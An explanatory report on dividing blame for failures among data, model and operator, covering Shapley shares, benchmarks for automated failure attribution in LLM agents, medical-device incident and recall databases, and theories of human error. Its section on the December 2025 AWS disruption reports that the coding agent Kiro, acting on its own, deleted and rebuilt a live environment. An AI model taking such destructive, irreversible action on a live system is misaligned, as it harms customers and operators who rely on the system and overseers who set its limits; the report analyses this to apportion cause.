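The errors removed by each repair alone add up to 120, but making all the repairs together removes only 96. Some errors can be fixed by more than one repair, so they are counted more than once in the first total.

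Shapley shares, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains of cooperating players, remove the double counting. An analyst imagines repairing the parts one after another, records how many errors each repair removes when its turn comes, and averages over all possible orders. Three parts have six possible orders. Data come first in two orders and remove 42 errors. They come second after the model in one order and remove 72 − 48 = 24, and second after the operator in another and remove 72 − 30 = 42. They come last in two orders and remove 96 − 66 = 30. The share for data is:

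(2 × 42 + 24 + 42 + 2 × 30) ÷ 6 = 35

The same calculation gives 35 errors for the model and 26 for the operator. The three shares add up to 96, leaving 14 errors that may come from chance, wrong labels or an untested part, such as the software that displays the alarms.

Another way to understand the shares is to sort the errors by what would have prevented them. This breakdown fits all seven results, assuming no repair causes new errors.

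| What would have prevented the error | Errors | Data share | Model share | Operator share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data repair | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the model repair | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Only the operator repair | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Either the data or the model repair | 18 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Either the model or the operator repair | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| All three repairs together | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
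| Total | 96 | 35 | 35 | 26 |

The single tests add up to 96 + 30 − 6 = 120 because they count 30 errors twice and miss the 6 that need all three repairs. The Shapley calculation divides each shared error equally among the parts involved. Equal division is a convention and doesn't show that the parts contributed equally.

The shares also depend on what counts as a correct part. Suppose the hospital tests a cheaper replacement model that can't handle poor data. Only repairing the data would now prevent the 18 errors that repairing either the data or the model would have prevented before. The data's share rises from 35 to 44 and the model's falls from 35 to 26, although the system that made the errors is the same. Similarly, the operator's share will be larger if investigators compare the nurse with a rested specialist rather than with an average colleague on the same shift.

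A hospital deciding what to repair first should use the test results rather than the shares. If it can afford one repair, it should repair the model, which would remove 48 errors. If it can afford two, repairing the data and either of the other parts would remove 72. It should also consider the cost of each repair, which the shares don't include.

Researchers already use Shapley shares in related problems. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses them to divide a loss of accuracy among shifts in the data, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses them for interacting steps in an agent's work. The second method has been accurate on artificial examples with known causes, which are much easier than real failures. Each added part doubles the number of combinations, so an agent with 20 steps has more than a million, and analysts have to estimate the shares from a sample of them.

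### Automated failure attribution in agents

An agent's log can run to hundreds of messages, so researchers have tried using language models to find the mistake. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failure logs from systems of several agents working together. They defined a decisive error as a step where replacing the wrong action with a correct one would turn the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest.

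Three experts decided where the decisive error was by reading the logs, without carrying out these substitutions. This took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. The best automated method for finding the agent responsible was right in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the step identified the right step in 14.2% of cases, only slightly better than the 12% expected from random guessing.

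Newer models are much better at this task. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on part of the same collection in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
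| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

If we give short and long logs equal weight, as the 2025 figures do, the best results are 74% for agents and 44% for steps. Judging from the percentages, the test had only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. One long log therefore changes a model's score on the long logs by 3.6 points, so the ranking of the models means little. Even the best model named the wrong step in most of the long logs.

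Uncertain labels limit what these scores can show. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the original cases and considered the label uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. Some runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, and different repairs could each make the same run succeed. In others, one agent gave an impossible instruction and another responded with an unrelated action, so attributing the failure to just one of them was arbitrary.

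A high score can also come from a pattern in the labels. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that always named the last step as the cause, without reading the log. It was right 67% to 96% of the time, because most of the agents had given up and the labels marked the point where they stopped. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, only 66 had an action that demonstrably made success impossible. On those 66, the rule did little better than chance.

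Another approach is to reverse the substitution by inserting one error into a successful run. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection built this way, Who&When Pro, which keeps only the 12,326 runs that failed after the insertion. The cause of each failure is known, but inserted errors may be unusually easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that, on a different collection, two trained classifiers were about 46 percentage points more accurate on inserted errors than on natural ones. A company that chose a tool by its score on inserted errors could therefore find it much less accurate on natural ones.

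The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to fix it and see whether the system then succeeds. Ma and colleagues edited an agent's plan or instructions at the suspected step and let the run continue. After these edits, 18% to 28% of failed runs succeeded on two sets of general tasks, as did 49% on a set of mathematics problems. The test confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the suspected causes and left the others undecided, sometimes because the agents didn't follow the edited instruction.

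Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, added a control for recoveries that happen by chance. Their agents handled refunds and stock in a simulated back office for an online shop. After a failure, a second model could replace one action, and the agent then continued from that point five times. The researchers also replayed the original action five times as a placebo. If four runs succeed after the replacement and one succeeds after the placebo, the score is 80% − 20% = 60 points.

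Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, averaging 51.3 points over 62 failures, but none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. For five of the failures, no model found a repair. The test left out failures that often went away on a second try, so it provides little evidence about intermittent faults. A successful repair also doesn't have to be made at the original mistake, because a later action can sometimes make the run succeed.

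Models that were good at explaining failures weren't always good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was one of the best at explaining failures afterwards, but it did worst of the five models tested when they watched runs as they happened and could change one action. An investigator can reasonably use such a model to suggest where to look, but should then test the suggestion by replaying the run.

### The AWS disruption of December 2025

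In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes on its own, and that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on. AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

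Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of the company's 39 regions, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the problem. It blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

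The two accounts mostly agree about the events and disagree about which one to call the cause. Amazon hasn't published the engineer's instructions, the role's permissions or Kiro's log, so outsiders can only test the claims as thought experiments:

- **Correct the role.** If the role hadn't allowed Kiro to delete the environment, the command would have failed and the service would probably have stayed up. This supports Amazon's account.
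- **Correct Kiro's choice.** If Kiro had repaired the environment without deleting it, the service would probably have stayed up despite the excessive permissions. This supports the Financial Times's sources.
- **Require a second approval.** A colleague who saw that the plan involved deleting a live system would probably have stopped it. Amazon later made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems.
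- **Replace Kiro with a person.** An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. Amazon's argument depends on this substitution, but it shows only that the deletion was possible, and the important question is how likely an engineer would have been to choose it.

Suppose, using invented rates, that an engineer would choose to delete a live environment in one of 10,000 tasks and an agent would do so in one of 500. If both had the same excessive permissions, engineers would cause one deletion per 10,000 tasks and agents would cause 20. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates for work done with or without them.

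If any one of the first three corrections would have prevented the interruption, the Shapley calculation assigns each a third of it. Amazon's phrase "user error" is therefore accurate about one cause, but the public evidence doesn't support "not AI". Blaming Kiro alone would be just as incomplete, because an agent's bad decision shouldn't be able to delete a live service. If Kiro was told to make only a small repair, its choice was a prediction error, but if it was told to rebuild the environment, the operator's mistake was larger.

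The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. Too few details are public to check either account.

### Human error as a cause

Safety researchers have long objected to investigations that stop at human error. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that investigators should identify the limits a system should have enforced and find out why it didn't enforce them. For the AWS disruption, one such limit would be that nobody can delete a live service without a second approval. Investigators would then ask why the engineer's role could bypass that limit, who checked such roles, and whether managers had pressed staff to use the agent.

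The safety researcher Sidney Dekker treats human error as the start of an investigation. In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, he argues that people usually do what makes sense to them given what they know, what they want and what they are paying attention to. Someone who already knows the outcome can easily miss this. Alexey Grigorev's approval of the "destroy" command looks reckless in hindsight, but he thought he was removing duplicate servers.

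In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the person nearest the failure. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even when that person had little control over the system. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. The Tempe crash partly fits this description because Arizona prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, even though the company's decisions had contributed to the crash.

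One reply is that individuals still make choices, and some choices deserve blame. The Tempe operator had a television show streaming on her phone while her job was to watch the road. If nobody is ever held responsible for such conduct, careful staff bear the risk that careless staff create. Managers and regulators act under pressure too, so if every act is explained by its circumstances, responsibility can spread so widely that nobody has to change anything.

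James Reason's Swiss cheese model emphasises management decisions, but he accepted that some unsafe acts are culpable. To identify them, he adopted the substitution test from the aviation specialist Neil Johnston, in which an investigator imagines other people with the same training in the same situation. If they would probably have done the same thing, punishing the person involved is unfair and won't prevent a repeat. If they wouldn't have, the person may be at fault, unless there were gaps in training or selection.

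The test gives different results in different cases. If AWS staff routinely gave agents their own permissions, as the Financial Times account suggests, another engineer might well have caused the same interruption. In Tempe, many trained operators would presumably not have played a show while driving, so the operator's responsibility is greater. But Uber seldom reviewed its recordings, so it had little idea how often its operators used their phones.

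The case for looking beyond the individual is stronger when the aim is to prevent accidents. Dismissing the engineer would have left everyone else with the same permissions, whereas compulsory review also protects against other engineers' mistakes. A Shapley share doesn't settle the separate question of who should answer for the harm. For example, a nurse who follows a faulty procedure may account for a large share of the errors without having been careless.

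Many companies haven't decided who is responsible when an AI agent makes a serious mistake. Entrepreneur describes a Wharton School survey that asked more than 1,000 managers and business owners who should answer for one. About a quarter named the employee using the agent, another quarter named that employee's manager, and a similar share named the company's risk team. Around 10% named the AI vendor, and about as many weren't sure.

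## What incident records show about each source

Researchers use collections of incident reports to learn how often each source causes failures, because rerunning a failed case can explain only that case. The main public collection for medical devices is MAUDE, an FDA database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to it, and patients and doctors may also report them.

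### 266 reports on machine-learning devices

MAUDE doesn't record whether a device uses machine learning, so researchers searched it for reports from January 2015 to October 2021 about 508 devices that earlier publications had described as AI. They kept only devices whose approval documents or marketing mentioned machine learning, which left 266 reports on 25 devices.

Two researchers independently decided what had gone wrong in each case and then resolved any disagreements. They concluded that 82% of the events concerned data input, 11% the device itself and 7% its use. The table breaks these groups down and matches them to the four sources of error.

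| What went wrong | Events | Closest source |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the device captured no data | 203 | None, because the equipment broke or stopped |
| Input: the device captured faulty data | 15 | Uncertain or corrupted data |
| Device: the algorithm gave a wrong result | 25 | Prediction error |
| Device: other software faults | 3 | Depends on the fault |
| Use: wrong settings, calibration or positioning | 11 | Operator mistake |
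| Use: unsuitable purpose or ignored instructions | 7 | Operator mistake |
| Output: the display froze | 1 | None |

These counts add up to 265. The missing event is probably a device or input problem, because the researchers elsewhere count 248 events that didn't involve use, one more than the table shows.

Most of the events behind the 82% figure had little to do with data, so the figure doesn't show that bad data cause most failures. Scanner arms moved unexpectedly, parts broke or overheated, and scans stopped midway. These events count as input problems only because a broken scanner can't supply an image. Just 15 events involved faulty data, such as cut-off images or blood-oxygen readings that seemed too high.

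Only 58 of the 266 events clearly fit one of the four sources. Of these, 25 (43%) were prediction errors, 18 (31%) were operator mistakes and 15 (26%) came from uncertain or corrupted data. Prediction errors outnumber data errors, the opposite of what the headline figure suggests. But 58 events are too few for a firm ranking, and some of the 25 prediction errors may have been caused by unnoticed problems in the input.

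One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 events. If all 184 were input problems, excluding them would cut the share of input problems from 82% to 41% (34 of the remaining 82 events). The share of device problems would rise to 34%, and the share of use problems to 22%.

The researchers also gave each event only one cause, so the counts don't measure how often errors from different sources combine. In one case, a staff member altered a radiotherapy plan with a wrong click and a reviewer missed the change, but the event counts as one use problem. Manufacturers wrote 241 of the 266 reports, and they have an interest in whether the blame falls on the device or its user. The maker of the consumer ECG device, for example, attributed the heart attack cases to use error.

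### Harm from use problems

Use problems were rarer than device and input problems, but reports of them more often described harm. Patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 use problems (56%) and 33 of the other 248 events (13%). The relative risk of harm was 4.2, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 7.

The mammography machine doesn't explain this difference, although it was involved in 26 of the 43 harmful events. With its events excluded, the relative risk would be 5.1 if all of them were device or input problems, or 4.3 if one ambiguous case, in which someone entered data incorrectly before a biopsy, was a use problem.

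Selective reporting could explain much more. A manufacturer may have to report a broken scanner arm that hurt nobody, because it could hurt someone next time, but a wrong setting that does no harm may go unnoticed.

Suppose 1,000 malfunctions and 1,000 use errors occur, and 50 of each harm a patient. Suppose also that the database receives all the harmful events, but only 35% of the harmless malfunctions and 4% of the harmless use errors. It would then hold about 382 malfunctions, 13% of them harmful, and 88 use errors, 57% of them harmful. Use errors would seem more than four times as dangerous as malfunctions, although the two are equally dangerous. The relative risk of 4.2 among reported events may therefore differ from the relative risk to patients.

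The types of harm also differed. Patients received extra X-rays in 23 of the 43 harmful events, usually because a failed scan had to be repeated. Use problems included radiation aimed at the wrong place and doses that were too high. These harms are a good reason to take use problems seriously even if the relative risk is exaggerated.

### Later studies of device reports

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE reports from a longer period, 2010 to 2023. They linked 943 reports to a set of 823 devices. A system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, which together make up 63% of the total. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their breakdown by product type, the four largest types account for 82%.

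Different products dominate the two studies, partly because the studies define AI devices differently. Babic and colleagues started from the FDA's list of AI devices. The analysis of the 266 reports excluded glucose meters because their approval documents showed no evidence of machine learning. Choosing which products to include can therefore change the apparent causes of failure more than any change in the devices themselves.

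Many of the 943 reports lack basic facts. The date of the event is missing from 32% of them, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13%. None of the reports states where the event happened. In some cases, the manufacturer tried to find out more but the user didn't reply or refused to help.

The recorded type of event can also be wrong. The database classifies two of the 943 events as deaths, but the caller in one case later clarified that the death was unrelated to the glucose monitor, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved in the other case. Among the 266 reports, one that described a patient's death was filed under "other".

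Even a detailed report may not identify the source of an error, because a prediction error and an operator mistake can have much the same result for the patient. One of the 266 reports concerns software that uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow through the heart's arteries. The software found no significant blockage in a patient who had had a heart attack, but a second analysis did. The researchers classified this as an algorithm error. Babic and colleagues describe a similar false negative in 2019, which the manufacturer's investigation attributed to a human analyst's mistake.

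In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) matched reports to devices by clearance number and found 489 reports on 36 of 691 devices, including 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 had no reports. Some may be very safe, but others may have few users or users who don't report problems.

### Recalls

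In a recall, a company removes or corrects a product that breaks FDA rules. Recalls are a useful second source because the company must give a reason. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) counts the root causes that the FDA lists for each recall. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines which devices companies recalled and what problems users and manufacturers had reported. MedTech Dive describes another study, led by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University.

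| Source | Devices studied | Recalls | Most common explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 113 recalls of 40 devices | Software issues (75% of recalls) |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | 162 recalls | Software design (42% of recalls) |
| Dai's study | 950 | 182 recalls of 60 devices | Diagnostic or measurement errors |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 devices recalled | Usage problems (reported for 12 recalled devices) |

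The four studies all rely on the FDA's list of AI devices, so they overlap heavily and are not independent evidence. They disagree mostly because they define causes differently. The same recall could fit both "software", which describes where the fault was, and "diagnostic error", which describes its effect.

Some software faults corrupt data rather than cause prediction errors. Lin and colleagues list recalls for software that flipped images, sent one scan to several patients or brought up another patient when staff compared scans. Another product's low sensitivity, which delayed diagnoses, is closer to a prediction error. The 42 root causes that Chen and colleagues found in FDA records don't separate corrupted data from prediction error.

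Many recalls also have no specific cause on record. In Chen and colleagues' study, 37 of the 162 recalls (23%) were still "under investigation by firm", compared with 9% of recalls for other devices that went through the same clearance process, and another two were listed as "other". Software design accounts for 55% of the remaining 123 recalls. The share across all 162 could be higher or lower, depending on the results of the unfinished investigations.

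The studies seem to disagree most about operators. Chen and colleagues found that companies attributed only 2 of 162 recalls to use error, while Ren and colleagues conclude that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. The data from the second study don't establish this, because it recorded whether anyone had ever reported a usage problem with a device, not whether that problem led to the recall. Of the recalled devices, 12 had reports of usage problems, 11 of software problems and 10 of output problems.

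Both results could also be true, because a company may respond to users' mistakes by changing its software or labels. If people keep misreading a screen, for example, the company may redesign it and record the cause as software design.

Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with a reported usage problem were 3.3 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as devices without one, but the 95% interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the data are compatible with no difference. The estimate for devices with reports coded "insufficient information" was similar, at 3.1, and companies had recalled 9 of these 18 devices. Reports with little detail may leave out serious faults, or a recall may prompt people to send in hurried reports.

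The study also used safety notices from 18 European countries, in which manufacturers announce corrections to their products. Two researchers independently assigned problem codes to 179 notices and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The kappa was 0.80, which is high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But two people who read the same notice can agree on the cause it gives even if the manufacturer identified the wrong one.

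The researchers found no matching MAUDE report or European notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, though they may have missed some matches because they searched by name. Even so, anyone who relied only on these two sources would have had no warning for roughly half of the recalled devices.

### Counts and rates

The number of reports about a device depends on three things:

reports = number of uses × failures per use × share of failures reported

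MAUDE gives only the number of reports, not the number of scans. Suppose one scanner has 200 reports from 4 million scans and another has 5 reports from 10,000 scans. The second has ten times as many reports per scan (50 per 100,000 compared with 5), but the first would look far more dangerous from the counts alone because it has 40 times as many reports.

Usage figures would still not be enough, because the share of failures that gets reported also varies. Babic and colleagues suggest that some manufacturers may have many reports because they report diligently. According to *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, people may not report a problem because they don't realise that a device was involved, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is uncommon.

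Missing reports also distort comparisons between sources, because staff notice some failures more easily than others. Suppose a device breaks down 100 times and gives 1,000 wrong results that look plausible. If staff report 80% of the breakdowns and 2% of the wrong results, the database will contain 80 breakdowns and 20 wrong results. Breakdowns would make up 80% of the reports but only 9% of the failures. The same effect may explain why 203 of the 266 reports involve devices that captured no data.

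Even a few incident reports can reveal that a failure is possible, though they can't show how likely it is. Babic and colleagues found only two reports about a platform that lets clinicians monitor patients remotely. In both, the platform had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but a repeat could be fatal.

### Drift and other failures without a malfunction

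A single wrong answer may not show that a model is faulty. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. Even a perfectly calibrated model would sometimes do this.

Poor calibration is visible only across a group of patients. If the device gives 100 patients an 80% risk and only 30 have the disease, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Detecting a smaller error takes more patients. If the true risk is 70%, typically 7 patients in a group of 10 would have the disease instead of 8, and nobody could distinguish that difference from chance.

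Drift is hard to report for the same reason. Each patient's doctor sees at most one wrong prediction, and no single event looks like a malfunction. Researchers found the weakness of Epic's sepsis model by comparing its scores with outcomes across thousands of hospital stays. That drift rarely appears in incident reports is therefore very weak evidence that it is rare.

Doctors may also stop using a poor model. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that gives unhelpful advice, so busy doctors ignore it. They have little reason to file a report, so the manufacturer may never learn that the tool doesn't work.

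Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on major changes to a model's training data or to the conditions in which people use it. Manufacturers would also check whether similar patients receive similar results. This would record some changes before they cause harm, but Babic and colleagues concede that patients can change without the manufacturer's knowledge.

### What reporting rules require about cause

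FDA rules require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. They usually have 30 days, or 5 if they must act quickly to prevent substantial harm to the public. The rules list user error, design, manufacture and labelling as possible factors, so a user's mistake doesn't exempt an event from reporting.

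A suspicion is enough to require a report from the manufacturer, even if the cause is unproven. This is sensible for an early-warning system, because waiting for proof could delay a warning for months. But it makes the database unreliable for counting how many failures each source caused.

Chen and colleagues explain that a company recalling a product must state its reason for removing or correcting it, and that FDA guidance points companies to a requirement to investigate the causes of defects. For the most serious recalls, FDA staff consider whether to inspect the company to find the root cause. In practice, the company usually does the analysis and the FDA checks whether the company's reasoning makes sense.

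Neither set has a category for the result of a substitution test, so a company could run one and still have to record the cause as "software design".

### Incident records outside medicine

Records in other fields are less systematic. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harmful or nearly harmful events involving AI. It covers many more kinds of system than MAUDE, but it depends on events becoming public, so a chatbot that embarrasses an airline is more likely to appear in it than a warehouse model that orders too much stock every week.

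Raji and colleagues, in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), sort failures of AI systems into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and misleading claims about what a system can do. Impossible tasks and misleading claims fall outside the four sources of error in this report. If a company sells software that claims to detect criminality from a person's face, better data and careful operators won't help, because the task itself makes no sense. The taxonomy is less useful for tracing a particular failure, because bad data could lead to an engineering failure or a failure after deployment, depending on when they entered the system.

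*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) focuses on whether anyone noticed the failure. The paper sorts 50 incidents into model drift, infrastructure, integration with other software, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. It describes them as real, but 14 are composites that Bajaj constructed from anonymised patterns. The other 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulatory filings and press reports. All six operations incidents are composites, so the collection provides no evidence about how often operations failures occur.

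Of the 36 public incidents, 19 (53%) were silent failures, which people discovered through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Five of the 19 were evaluation failures, which the paper defines as silent. Excluding those five, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent. Both figures could be far from the true rate, because the collection can't include silent failures that nobody discovered.

Bajaj classified all the incidents, and a second person independently classified 20 of them. They agreed on all 20 (kappa = 1.00), but with so small a sample, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 83%. Bajaj discloses that the second person wrote one of the papers cited. An automated classifier matched 49 of the 50 labels, but Bajaj had developed its rules on the same incidents, so this doesn't show that the classifier would work on new ones.

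The classes also mix causes with consequences. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court case, a lawyer submitted a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The invented cases were prediction errors, and the lawyer's failure to check them was an operator mistake. Bajaj files the incident under safety and compliance because of its legal consequences. This classification may help a company decide which department should respond, but counting the incidents in each class doesn't show how often prediction errors or operator mistakes caused them.
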